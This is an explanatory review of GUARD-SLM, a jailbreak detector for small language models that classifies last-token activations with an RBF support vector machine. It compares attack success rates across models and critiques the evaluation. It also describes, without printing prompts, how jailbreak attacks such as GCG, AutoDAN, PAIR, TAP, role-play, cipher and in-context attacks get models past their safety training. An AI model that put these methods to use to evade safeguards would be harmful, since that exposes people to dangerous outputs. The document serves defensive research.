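# Token-activation classifiers as jailbreak defences for small language models

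## What is a jailbreak, and how exposed are small language models?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to carry out a harmful request its developers trained it to refuse. A token-activation classifier defends against jailbreaks by using the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt to label the prompt benign or malicious, and it blocks malicious prompts before the model writes anything. *GUARD-SLM* (Mia, Molto and colleagues, 2026) applied this design specifically to small language models and reported near-perfect detection on three of them. The value of this defence depends partly on how often jailbreaks succeed against unprotected small models. Published average success rates range from about 20% to more than 70%, depending on the model, the attacks and the judge used to score them.

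A small language model has roughly 100 million to 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The upper limit is a convention, and Mia and colleagues set it at 8 billion, while Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, set it at 5 billion. Models within either limit run on modest hardware. At 4 bits per parameter, 7 billion parameters take up about 3.5 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. Local use is cheap and private, but Wang and colleagues point out that screening requests and tracing abuse, which a cloud provider can do, become much harder once the model runs offline on someone's own device.

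A model that has only learned to predict text will continue a harmful text as fluently as a harmless one. Developers then try to change this through safety training. They fine-tune the model on conversations in which the assistant refuses dangerous requests, and often train it further to favour the kinds of answers people preferred when comparing alternatives. This gives the model a tendency to refuse rather than a rule that the software enforces, and the tendency can fail on inputs unlike those in the training data.

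A jailbreak is an altered form of a direct harmful prompt, which states its request plainly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the alteration as a function τ that turns a base prompt *P* into *P′* = τ(*P*), for example by appending a suffix or re-encoding the text. For a direct prompt, τ changes nothing. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, likewise separate the hazard (what harm the answer could do) from the attack (how the prompt gets the model to answer), since one attack can be used with any hazard. The distinction matters for a classifier because it might learn to recognise the request, the alteration, or some mixture of them.

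### From prompt to activation

Suppose someone sends the prompt "How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?" to Llama-2-7B, one of the three models on which Mia and colleagues tested their defence. A tokenizer splits the text into about ten tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token and passes these vectors through 32 layers, one after another. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from other tokens into each token's vector, and a feed-forward step then transforms each vector separately. The resulting vector is the token's activation at that layer, so this prompt produces about 320 activations.

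Llama-2-7B is a decoder-only transformer, so each token's activation can depend only on that token and the ones before it. Only the last token's activation can depend on the whole prompt. The model also uses the last token to begin its answer. After the final layer, it converts that token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one as the first output token. It then appends that token to the text and repeats the procedure for the next.

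"The last-token activation at layer 13" means a list of 4,096 numbers, available before the model has produced any output. GUARD-SLM's classifier takes one such list as its only input. Anyone reproducing the work should check the layer numbering. Mia and colleagues number the layers 0 to 31 in their results, so layer 13 in their algorithm is the output of the fourteenth layer. But in one of the paper's equations, layer 0 is the token vectors before any processing, which would make layer 13 the output of the thirteenth layer.

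### How researchers count successes and mistakes

Five measures recur in this literature. The numbers in the examples are invented.

| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Share of attack prompts that draw a harmful answer, as a judge scores it | 44 harmful answers to 100 attack prompts: 44% |
| Detection rate | Share of malicious prompts that the classifier flags | 190 flags on 200 malicious prompts: 95% |
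| False-positive rate | Share of benign prompts that the classifier flags | 6 flags on 200 benign prompts: 3% |
| Over-refusal | Share of benign prompts that get no answer, whichever component refused them | The classifier blocks 6 of 200 and the model declines 8 more: 7% |
| AUROC | Probability that a random malicious prompt scores above a random benign one; 0.5 is chance | Malicious scores 0.9 and 0.6, benign scores 0.7 and 0.2: the malicious score is higher in 3 of 4 pairs, so 0.75 |

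Detection rate and false-positive rate both depend on a threshold, the score above which the classifier blocks a prompt. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more innocent prompts. AUROC summarises how well the scores separate attacks from innocent prompts over all thresholds, so a high AUROC does not guarantee that any particular threshold is usable.

A classifier can also have a high detection rate without lowering ASR. If a set of attack prompts never works on a given model, a classifier that flags all of them has a perfect detection rate but prevents no harm.

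Of the five, ASR is the hardest to compare between papers because it depends on the judge, usually another language model, and on what the judge has to decide. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), the first-generation Gemma 7B has an ASR of 21.3% if an answer must be both non-refusing and harmful, and 59.4% if every non-refusal counts. Small models are harder to judge because their replies are often muddled. Pal (2026), in *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, found that 31.1% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's replies to jailbreaks were neither a clear refusal nor a clear compliance. Pal also found that agreement between the judge and a human checker fell as a model's ASR rose (a correlation of −0.96 across twelve models), so the measurements are least reliable for the models with the highest ASRs.

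ASR also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, a paper that counts single attempts will report an ASR of about 10%, while one that counts any success in ten attempts will report about 65%. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two ASRs can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and both measure them validly. Few of the comparisons between studies below would fully meet both conditions, but comparisons within a study are more reliable.

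### The nine attacks in the GUARD-SLM study

Mia and colleagues used nine attacks from earlier papers, including GCG and AutoDAN, which optimise text automatically. GCG searches for a string of tokens to append to the request, guided by the target model's gradients, which show how changes in the input would shift the output. This string usually looks like gibberish. AutoDAN starts from human-written jailbreak templates and evolves them with a genetic algorithm, so its prompts stay closer to ordinary prose.

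PAIR and TAP use a second language model to rewrite the request and revise it based on the target's responses. PAIR does this in a simple loop, while TAP explores a tree of rewrites. DeepInception uses role play to set the request inside a fictional scenario. Cipher (short for CipherChat) and CodeChameleon encode or encrypt the request so that it no longer appears in plain words. ICA places examples of harmful compliance in the context before the request, for the model to imitate.

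Jailbroken, the ninth, covers a set of hand-made transformations and is named after a paper by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), who traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses of safety training. The first is conflict between objectives, where a prompt sets a model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse harm. The second is mismatched generalisation, where a model can understand unusual input, such as encoded text, that its safety training never covered.

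The attacks differ in the access they require and the abilities the target model must have. GCG requires access to the model's internals, which anyone who downloads an open model has. PAIR requires only the model's replies. An encoded request can succeed only if the model can decode it, which is one reason an attack that works on a strong model may fail on a weaker one.

### Attack success without a defence

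Wang and colleagues ran the broadest survey of small models. They first circulated it in March 2025, with Zhang as first author, and revised it for a 2026 conference. The revised version covers 59 models from 15 families, with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters. They tested each model on 70 harmful questions across 14 risk categories, using 12 methods, one of which was to ask the question directly. For 61.0% of the models (36 of 59), ASR averaged over the 12 methods exceeded 0.4. When asked directly, 37.3% (22 of 59) gave harmful answers to more than half of the questions.

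The 37.3% figure is arguably more troubling, because those models complied with harmful requests without a jailbreak. A classifier that recognised only the text a jailbreak adds around a harmful request would not protect them.

The attack success rate (ASR) varies widely between model families. On direct questions it was 14.3% for Phi-4-mini and 10.0% for Qwen2-1.5B, but 75.7% for both StableLM-2-1.6B and Dolly-v2-3b. Some of the low scores have little to do with safety. The MobiLlama models have an ASR below 10% against Crescendo, an attack that builds up over several turns, yet they answer more than half of the direct questions. When Wang and colleagues scored how relevant the replies were to the question, the families that best resisted complex attacks also had the least relevant replies. These models seem to lose track of what is being asked before they get to the harmful part. Even successful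 attacks on weak models often produce little that an attacker could use. For example, the Dolly model's harmful answers mostly repeat themselves.

Mia and colleagues tested seven models of up to 8 billion parameters and three of 13 or 14 billion. They took harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection, and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Of the seven small models, Llama-2-7B had the lowest average ASR over the nine attacks (43.84%), followed by Vicuna-7B (55.26%), Qwen1.5-7B (58.87%), Mistral-7B (68.33%), Gemma-7B (69.11%), OpenChat-3.5 (71.58%) and Yi-6B (73.99%). The averages reported for Qwen1.5-7B and Yi-6B differ slightly from the averages of their table rows, which are 58.06% and 73.54%, but the differences don't change the ranking.

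The averages combine attacks with very different success rates. AutoDAN succeeded at least 98% of the time on every small model. ICA succeeded on every attempt against Gemma-7B but on none against Llama-2-7B. GCG almost always failed on six of the seven models, but succeeded 42.69% of the time on Yi.

That GCG result conflicts with the larger survey, in which Wang and colleagues measured a GCG success rate of 57.1% on Qwen1.5-4B and 44.3% on Gemma-2B. Mia and colleagues got 0.00% on the 7-billion-parameter models of the same two families in the GUARD-SLM study. For AutoDAN the difference is reversed, with 7.1% on Gemma-2B in the survey and 98.27% on Gemma-7B in the GUARD-SLM study. Model size is unlikely to explain such large differences in opposite directions. A more likely cause is how each team ran the attacks. GCG works best when the attacker optimises the suffix against the target model,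 and suffixes optimised on another model often fail. Mia and colleagues say that they collected optimised jailbreak prompts from a public repository, which would fit this explanation, though they do not specify which model each attack's prompts targeted. Because an attack's strength depends on how it is run, near-zero success for GCG in these tests is weak evidence that small models can withstand it.

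### Does a larger model resist better?

Mia and colleagues conclude that small models are more vulnerable than larger ones. The average attack success rate (ASR) was about 63% for the seven small models and 45% for the three larger ones. But four of the small models have no larger model from the same family in the test. In the three families with both sizes, the averages are closer, at about 52% for the small models and 45% for the larger ones. The table gives the ASR for those families in per cent, on AdvBench and without any defence.

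| Attack | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | Qwen1.5 7B | Qwen1.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 98.65 | 32.08 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 46.75 |
| PAIR | 13.85 | 10.38 | 92.88 | 67.69 | 57.50 | 43.08 |
| TAP | 59.62 | 44.81 | 99.81 | 74.81 | 94.62 | 70.96 |
| GCG | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Cipher | 86.35 | 81.59 | 39.42 | 55.58 | 76.59 | 69.86 |
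| DeepInception | 36.92 | 25.77 | 2.31 | 81.73 | 83.27 | 74.23 |
| CodeChameleon | 56.54 | 69.04 | 27.69 | 81.73 | 67.70 | 24.23 |
| ICA | 0.00 | 0.00 | 91.92 | 78.27 | 2.12 | 0.00 |
| Jailbroken | 42.44 | 31.03 | 43.33 | 35.45 | 40.71 | 16.03 |
| Average, as published | 43.84 | 32.74 | 55.26 | 63.92 | 58.87 | 38.37 |

Two families improve with size and one gets worse, but two of these three results each depend heavily on a single figure. AutoDAN accounts for about two thirds of Llama-2's improvement. Without it, the average ASR drops only from 37.0% at 7B to 32.8% at 13B. Vicuna's deterioration depends on the 2.31% for DeepInception at 7B. Mia and colleagues also ran this attack on the same model with requests from HarmBench, another standard collection, and it succeeded 86.50% of the time. Replacing the 2.31% with that figure would raise Vicuna-7B's average to 64.6%, slightly above the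 larger Vicuna model's, so Vicuna would no longer get worse with size. This substitution mixes two datasets, so it only tests how fragile the result is. Only Qwen1.5 improves across most attacks, with a lower ASR on eight of the nine.

Seven to 13 billion parameters is also a narrow range for detecting an effect of size. Pal tested a much wider range of models, using harmful requests placed in published jailbreak templates. In the Qwen2.5 family, ASR fell from 70.8% at 0.5 billion parameters to 51.2% at 7 billion and 12.6% at 72 billion. In the Llama family, it fell from 65.6% at 1 billion to 17.4% at 70 billion. Pal acknowledges that other things changed along with size. The small models ran locally with 4-bit parameters, the large ones ran on hosted services with other settings, and the Llama models come from two generations. The 4-bit compression probably does not explain the small models'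 higher ASR, since Wang and colleagues found that compressing Qwen2.5 models slightly lowered their ASR. However, hosted services may apply their own filters, and Pal could not separate the effect of those filters from that of the model.

Wang and colleagues found almost no relation between size and average ASR among models of up to 5 billion parameters (a rank correlation of +0.11, not statistically significant). Larger models did significantly worse against two attacks, AutoDAN (a correlation of +0.44) and SimpleAdaptive (+0.50), which combines an elaborate template with an optimised suffix. In their Qwen3 results, ASR on direct questions falls from 35.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 20.0% at 14 billion, while ASR under SimpleAdaptive rises from 41.4% to 95.7%. Average ASR is almost the same at 4 and 14 billion parameters (40.5% and 40.6%).

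These findings conflict less than they seem to. Larger models in a family tend to be better at refusing plain requests and, in Pal's tests, stock templates. They are also better at following long or convoluted instructions, which helps attacks that depend on the model understanding them. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) gives further evidence of the second tendency, since ASR rose with size under attacks that use gradients or output probabilities. The benchmark by Maple and colleagues, which uses only single prompts from known techniques, instead suggests that smaller models are more vulnerable. Jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers by an average of 7.57 percentage points across eight open models, but by about 21 points for the three smallest. However, three models is a tiny sample, and the benchmark counts models of up to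 31 billion parameters as small.

Among small models, training probably matters more than size. Vicuna-7B is a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on user conversations, and its average ASR is 11 points higher at the same size. Wang and colleagues found that MiniCPM-2B's ASR on direct questions rose from 18.6% to 45.7% after a further round of preference training. They suspect that the preference data rewarded helpfulness and contained too few refusals. Pal found that Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had less than half the ASR of Llama-3.2-3B (25.4% against 53.8%), and this remained true after subtracting every incoherent reply from the successes (16.2% against 36.4%). In *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about crimes under U.S. law, the smallest model tested, Gemma-2B, resisted attacks better than much larger ones. It refused 62.9% to 92.4% of the time, depending on the attack, though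 the open models in that comparison did not face the iterative attacks.

All ten models in the GUARD-SLM tables date from 2023 or early 2024, so they were at least two years old when the study appeared. Later models are not uniformly safer. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* reports an ASR of about 20% for the first two generations, 33–35% for Gemma 3 and 7–15% for Gemma 4. However, the models also grow from 7 to 31 billion parameters across these generations, which puts the Gemma 4 model well outside the small class. Among small models released in 2025, Wang and colleagues measured average ASRs of 40.5% for Qwen3-4B, 38.8% for Gemma-3-1B and 27.5% for Phi-4-mini, compared with 44.2% for the older Qwen1.5-4B. The age of the GUARD-SLM models therefore probably does not explain their vulnerability to jailbreaks, but it does make their individual ASRs a poor guide to any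 small model someone would choose today.

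## How does a classifier read a jailbreak from the last token?

GUARD-SLM compares a new prompt's last-token activation with stored activations from prompts labelled malicious or benign. If the new activation resembles the malicious examples more than the benign ones, the model refuses. Earlier studies had introduced most of this design by the end of 2024, and they help explain what such a classifier may be detecting.

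### From probes to prompt filters

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained on a model's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the technique to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio, who used probes to find out what information a linear classifier could extract from each layer of a frozen network. Researchers later used probes as safety monitors. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) gives the general form as p = σ(f(A)), where A is a table of activations at one layer, with one row per token. The function f reduces the table to a single number, and the sigmoid σ converts that number to a score between 0 and 1. The activations require no extra computation, because the model already produces them to answer the user.

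Kawasaki, Davis and Abbas (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Attacks With Residual Stream Activation Analysis*, applied the idea to attack prompts. In their broadest test, they ran 50,000 prompts, half attacks and half benign, through six models from TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) to Llama-2-13B. At each layer, they averaged the activations of all the prompt's tokens into one vector and trained a separate classifier with LightGBM, a program that combines many small decision trees. Accuracy averaged 99.9% on every model and stayed there when they kept only prompts within the same range of lengths.

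This is weaker evidence about the models' internal processing than it seems. On Llama-2-7B, a classifier trained on the token vectors before the first transformer layer did just as well. Those vectors contain little more than which tokens are in the prompt, so vocabulary alone was enough to separate the two datasets. Kawasaki and colleagues also tried WildJailbreak, a dataset in which attacks and benign prompts both use role play. Accuracy fell to 74.0% for TinyLlama and 85.4% for Llama-2-13B. On Llama-2-7B, classifiers trained on the middle layers did better than those trained on the raw token vectors. The model's processing seems to help most when attacks and benign prompts look alike.

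In *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained two small classifiers, a linear one and a neural network with 100 neurons, using only the last token's activations. The activations came from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. After the first few layers, both classifiers distinguished malicious questions from normal ones with more than 95% accuracy. The classifiers were about as accurate on base models, which have had no safety training, so Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn the distinction during pre-training. They wanted to explain how safety training works and did not build a defence.

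Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built such a classifier in *HSF*. Their Hidden State Filter joins the final layer's activations for up to the last eight tokens into one vector. If a small classifier scores this vector as harmful, the filter blocks the prompt before the model generates anything. A filter trained on one model does not work on another, so each model needs its own. Qian and colleagues studied Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, the same three models on which Mia and colleagues later tested GUARD-SLM. All three are small language models by the 8-billion-parameter definition, so this kind of defence already existed for small language models under another name.

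In *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on much smaller models, the versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. The probe on the smallest model had only 897 parameters: one weight for each of the 896 numbers in an activation, plus an offset. Its best F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.95 on unsafe content and 0.98 on prompt injections (attempts to override the instructions a developer gave the model). It outscored GPT-4o on both tasks with fewer than 100 training examples. However, nobody had altered the requests in the unsafe content dataset to get past a filter, so the 0.95 does not measure how well the probe detects jailbreaks.

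GUARD-SLM combines a focus on small models with a check that reads only the last token and runs before generation. It adds a classifier with a curved boundary, trained on more prompts than any of these studies used. Others were working on similar designs at about the same time. For example, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) trained a lightweight classifier on each layer's activations and attention outputs.

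### GUARD-SLM step by step

Mia and colleagues describe their method as two algorithms. The first trains the classifier on prompts labelled 0 for benign or 1 for malicious. For each prompt, the program runs the language model once and keeps the last-token activation at one chosen layer. After processing all the prompts, it fits the classifier to these activations and their labels, leaving the language model's parameters unchanged.

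The second algorithm runs whenever a user sends a prompt:

1. Put the prompt into the model's input format.
2. Run the model over it once, keeping the activations.
3. Take the last token's activation, h, at the chosen layer.
4. Standardise h.
5. Pass the result to the classifier, which returns 0 or 1.
6. If the label is 1, return a refusal. If it is 0, let the model generate its answer.

The paper does not specify the input format in step 1. A chat model's input would normally follow its chat template, which surrounds the user's words with markers for the start and end of the instruction. The last token is then part of the closing marker and is the same for every prompt. Without a template, the last token would be the user's final word or punctuation mark. Anyone reproducing the work has to use the same format for training and deployment, since changing the last token would change the activation.

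Mia and colleagues set a maximum input of 512 tokens and do not describe what happens to longer prompts. Many tokenizers cut from the end by default. If theirs did, the "last token" of a long jailbreak would come from somewhere in the middle of the prompt, while a short benign prompt would still end in the closing marker. The classifier could then separate the two without any information about harm. The paper does not give enough detail about the code to determine whether this affected the published results.

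Step 4 computes (h − μ)/σ for each of the 4,096 numbers in a Llama-2-7B activation, where h is the number's value, μ is its mean over the training prompts and σ is its standard deviation. If a number has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a value of 0.3 becomes 2. The classifier uses distances between activations, and without this step the few numbers with the widest ranges would dominate those distances.

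In step 6, Mia and colleagues say that generation continues from the states the model has already computed, so the check does not require a second pass over the prompt. But their pseudocode calls the model's generate function on the original prompt, which, taken literally, would process the prompt again. To avoid this, an implementation has to give that function the saved states.

### How a support vector machine decides

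The classifier in step 5 is a support vector machine (SVM), a standard method for dividing labelled examples into two classes. If a sheet of paper has red and blue dots with a gap between the colours, many straight lines could separate them. A linear SVM picks the line with the widest empty strip on either side. Only the dots at the edges of that strip, called the support vectors, determine where the line goes.

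Real classes usually overlap, so the method lets some examples fall inside the strip or on the wrong side, but penalises them. The setting C controls the size of the penalty. The higher C is, the further the boundary bends to fit awkward examples and the fewer mistakes the method allows. Mia and colleagues use C = 1.0, the default in scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library.

GUARD-SLM's SVM also uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two vectors are. Its radial basis function (RBF) kernel is

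K(u, v) = exp(−γ‖u − v‖²)

where ‖u − v‖² is the squared distance between the vectors, which is the sum of the squared differences between their matching numbers. K is 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The setting γ controls how quickly it falls.

To classify a new activation u, the SVM compares it with every support vector vᵢ and adds up the results:

s(u) = b + Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(u, vᵢ)

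The label yᵢ is +1 if the stored example is malicious and −1 if it is benign. Training sets the weight αᵢ to a value between 0 and C, and b is a fixed offset. Stored examples that resemble the input raise its score if they are malicious and lower it if they are benign. The classifier labels the input malicious if the score is positive.

### A worked example

Mia and colleagues set γ to "scale", which makes scikit-learn calculate it as 1 / (number of features × variance of the data). Standardised data has a variance of 1, so for Llama-2-7B, which has 4,096 features, γ is 1/4,096.

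Two unrelated activations differ in all 4,096 of their numbers. After standardisation, the squared difference between two independent values averages 2, so the squared distance between the activations is about 8,192. The kernel value is then exp(−8,192/4,096) = exp(−2), or about 0.135. For two similar activations at a squared distance of 1,024, it is exp(−0.25), or about 0.78.

Suppose the SVM stored only four examples and has an offset of −0.1. A new prompt arrives whose activation is close to malicious example A. (The weights and distances are invented, and a real classifier would store many more examples.)

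| Stored example | Weight | Squared distance | K | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, malicious | 1.0 | 1,024 | 0.779 | +0.779 |
| B, malicious | 0.6 | 8,192 | 0.135 | +0.081 |
| C, benign | 1.0 | 8,192 | 0.135 | −0.135 |
| D, benign | 0.6 | 6,144 | 0.223 | −0.134 |

The contributions add up to +0.591. With the offset, the score is about +0.49, so the classifier labels the prompt malicious and the model refuses.

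A prompt at a squared distance of 8,192 from all four examples gets a score equal to the offset, −0.1, and passes as benign. Its malicious and benign contributions cancel because SVM training makes the weights of the two classes add up to the same total (here 1.6 each).

In the full classifier, the offset also determines the verdict on any prompt equally unlike every stored example, however harmful the request is. Real prompts are never equidistant from the examples, but the further they are from the training data, the more the offset matters. Mia and colleagues do not report its value, so their paper does not show whether the classifier blocks or allows by default.

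The published version also uses only the final label, with probability estimates switched off, so its threshold is fixed at zero. An operator who wanted fewer false positives could take the underlying score from scikit-learn and set a higher threshold.

### Flat and curved boundaries

A linear probe computes w·h + b, a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation plus an offset. The points where this sum is zero form a flat surface, with "malicious" on one side and "benign" on the other. If benign prompts formed a cluster and attacks surrounded it, no flat surface could separate them. A classifier with an RBF kernel can have a closed boundary around the cluster, or several separate closed boundaries.

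γ controls how sharply the boundary can curve. At 1/4,096, even unrelated examples have a similarity of 0.135, so each classification depends on many stored examples and the boundary curves gently. If γ were ten times larger, the similarity would fall to 0.08 at a squared distance of 1,024 and to practically zero at 8,192, so the classifier would respond only to near-copies of its training prompts.

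It is unclear whether GUARD-SLM needs a curved boundary, because Mia and colleagues do not report a linear probe trained on the same data. Zhou and colleagues offer indirect evidence that curvature might matter only in early layers. They trained a linear SVM and a small neural network, which can draw curved boundaries, to sort prompts into normal, malicious and jailbreak. After the first layer of Mistral-7B v0.2, the SVM scored 31.8%, no better than guessing, while the neural network scored 97.3%. By the fifth layer both exceeded 98%. The early gap may not be due to curvature, however, since Zhou and colleagues used default settings and mention no standardisation, and a linear SVM can fail just because its inputs are very small numbers.

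Flat boundaries are also more flexible in 4,096 dimensions than in two. With fewer training examples than dimensions, a flat surface can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only accuracy on prompts outside the training set is informative. Kawasaki and colleagues checked for this problem by shuffling the labels and retraining, and accuracy on the test prompts dropped to about 50%.

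### What the training set contains

Mia and colleagues assembled 94,320 prompts for the stage of their method that compares layers and trains the classifier.

| Type of prompt | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 52,000 | 55.1% |
| Direct malicious | 32,490 | 34.4% |
| Optimised jailbreak | 9,830 | 10.4% |

The jailbreaks cover all nine attacks, including some that use fixed templates rather than optimisation. There are 2,080 Cipher prompts, 1,560 from Jailbroken, 1,370 each from AutoDAN, GCG and PAIR, and 520 each from CodeChameleon, DeepInception, ICA and TAP. AdvBench contains 520 requests, and six of the nine counts are multiples of 520, so much of the jailbreak set probably consists of the same requests in different wrappings.

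The benign prompts come from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy." Few people would write such a request in cipher or set it inside nested fictional scenes. A classifier could therefore do well on the jailbreak part of this training set by recognising unusual encoding or framing, without any information about harm. That shortcut would not work on WildJailbreak, where Kawasaki and colleagues saw accuracy drop.

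The direct malicious prompts should counteract this, since a plainly worded harmful request has no wrapping to recognise. But some prompts in this category may be jailbreaks. Its main sources are AdvBench and JailBreakV-28K, and Mia and colleagues describe the latter as a collection of jailbreak prompts. They do not specify whether they used its plain requests or the jailbroken versions.

The labels describe the type of prompt, not whether it worked. GCG almost never succeeded against the three models in this part of the study, yet all 1,370 GCG prompts count as malicious. Kawasaki and colleagues defend the same choice, arguing that an operator would want to know about failed attacks too. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026), which scores prompts from activations at several layers, also treats whether a jailbreak succeeds as out of scope. A "malicious" verdict from any of these classifiers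 therefore does not predict that the model would have complied.

### How the layer is chosen

Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B each have 32 layers, so the last token has 32 candidate activations. Mia and colleagues train an SVM on each layer and pick the layer whose SVM classifies best. In their settings, they give layer 13 as an example. It had the highest detection rate on the Jailbroken attack for both Llama-2 and Vicuna, though later layers did better on direct harmful prompts.

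Trying every layer takes little compute, since one run of the model produces all 32 activations. But if a researcher compares 32 classifiers on the test prompts and reports the best score on those same prompts, the score will be somewhat too high. Researchers usually avoid this by choosing the layer on a separate validation set. Mia and colleagues do not mention one, but they do publish results for every layer, so readers can see how much the choice matters.

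### Why the last token?

Only the last token's activation can depend on the whole prompt. Qian and colleagues argue that it should hold both the model's understanding of the request and its plan for responding. Zhou and colleagues add that using this activation alone is practical because the classifier then receives a vector of the same size for prompts of any length.

Zhou and colleagues used their three-way task to test whether the last token carries information from the whole prompt. Before the first layer, their classifiers scored 31% to 33%, no better than guessing, because the chat template ends every prompt with the same token, which always starts with the same vector. After one layer, the linear SVM reached 85.3% on Llama-2-7B. By then, attention had copied enough information from the earlier tokens to tell most prompts apart. The averaged vectors that Kawasaki and colleagues used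 didn't depend on this copying, because they included the user's own words from the start.

GUARD-SLM's classifier takes one token's vector and produces one verdict for the whole prompt. The phrase "token activation" in the paper's full title can mislead, because the classifier does not score every token, as some other designs do. It cannot show which words led to a refusal. It runs only once, before the answer begins, so nothing the model writes afterwards can trigger it.

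### The t-SNE plots

Mia and colleagues support their choice of method with plots of the last-token activations at all 32 layers of the three models. To make the plots, they first compressed each activation to 128 numbers with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data varies most. They then used t-SNE, which arranges high-dimensional points in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. They ran it for 1,000 iterations with a perplexity of 30, a setting that determines roughly how many neighbours count for each point.

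Mia and colleagues describe plots in which benign prompts form compact clusters at every layer. Direct malicious prompts lie away from these clusters, but overlap with them in some models and layers. The optimised jailbreaks lie further out and form their own clusters, which are most distinct in the late layers. The researchers conclude that jailbreaks are visible in every layer, and that the pattern does not depend on the model.

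t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods but distorts larger distances, so a wide gap in the plot may not be wide in the original space. It also tends to even out differences in density, which makes a cluster's compactness hard to interpret. A different perplexity or random seed can change the arrangement, and Mia and colleagues report only one of each. The SVM uses the full 4,096 numbers rather than the plots, so it may easily separate two groups that overlap in a plot.

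A two-dimensional plot of activations can miss a real difference between harmful and benign prompts. Qian and colleagues plotted last-token activations on two PCA axes, using 100 harmful requests and 100 benign rewrites of similar length. The two groups separated clearly in the three chat models but not in WizardLM-30B-Uncensored, a model without safety training. They took this as a sign that models learn to distinguish the two through safety training. Yet Kawasaki and colleagues classified prompts just as accurately on another uncensored model, and Zhou and colleagues did so on base models. These studies used different models and prompts, but the most likely explanation is that WizardLM's activations also differed between harmful and benign prompts, in directions that the two axes left out.

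Even if the clusters are real, the plots don't show what the prompts in each cluster have in common. DeepInception puts every request into much the same nested story, so its 520 prompts would probably cluster together even if the requests inside were harmless. The plots would need to include benign requests in the same jailbreak templates to separate the effect of the template from that of the request, but Mia and colleagues list no such prompts in their data.

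## What detection accuracy has been reported, and what does it measure?

GUARD-SLM flagged at least 99.5% of the prompts from eight of the nine attacks, on all three models and at all 32 layers. However, the jailbreaks in its training data came from the same nine attacks, so these figures are good evidence that the classifier recognises familiar kinds of jailbreak but much weaker evidence that it recognises harm. The result tables also give no false-positive rate, so they don't show how often it would block an innocent user.

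### Detection at each layer

Mia and colleagues trained a classifier for each layer of Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. They tested the classifiers on harmful HarmBench requests, both stated plainly and in the nine kinds of jailbreak. Every classifier flagged every AutoDAN, Cipher, DeepInception, CodeChameleon and ICA prompt. On PAIR, TAP and GCG, the lowest detection rate at any layer was 99.5%.

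Detection varied more on direct prompts and on Jailbroken, the mixed set of hand-made transformations. The table gives detection rates in per cent at selected layers.

| Layer | Direct, Llama-2 | Direct, Vicuna | Direct, Mistral | Jailbroken, Llama-2 | Jailbroken, Vicuna | Jailbroken, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.0 | 50.0 | 52.52 | 86.36 | 87.64 | 86.50 |
| 5 | 81.5 | 77.5 | 79.0 | 89.78 | 92.24 | 93.93 |
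| 10 | 92.5 | 86.5 | 90.5 | 98.48 | 93.78 | 97.12 |
| 13 | 96.5 | 87.5 | 97.0 | 99.26 | 97.17 | 98.72 |
| 16 | 99.5 | 91.0 | 97.5 | 99.19 | 94.67 | 97.86 |
| 22 | 99.5 | 93.5 | 98.5 | 98.52 | 93.28 | 96.09 |
| 31 | 99.5 | 88.5 | 98.5 | 98.47 | 90.76 | 93.38 |

On direct prompts, detection peaked at 99.5% for Llama-2 (from layer 16 onwards), 93.5% for Vicuna (layers 22 to 25) and 99.0% for Mistral (layers 26 and 29). On Jailbroken, detection peaked in earlier layers, at 99.26% for Llama-2 (layer 13), 97.17% for Vicuna (layer 13) and 98.74% for Mistral (layer 14).

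Mia and colleagues write that detection of direct prompts exceeds 99% in most middle and late layers of all three models. Their figures support this only for Llama-2. For Vicuna, detection of direct prompts never exceeds 93.5%, and no single layer works well on both direct and jailbroken prompts. Its classifier misses 12.5% of direct prompts and 2.8% of jailbroken prompts at layer 13, and 6.5% and 6.7% at layer 22.

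The choice of layer is easier for Llama-2, where layer 16 is better than layer 13, the example in the paper's settings. The classifier at layer 16 misses one direct prompt in 200 and 0.81% of Jailbroken prompts. At layer 13, it misses seven direct prompts, and its miss rate on Jailbroken prompts is only 0.07 percentage points lower.

### What "accuracy" means in these results

Mia and colleagues call these figures accuracy, which normally measures correct verdicts on both malicious and benign prompts and so can differ from the share of attacks caught. The difference matters for direct prompts at layer 0. If half the test prompts were benign, a classifier that labelled everything benign would score 50% while catching no attacks.

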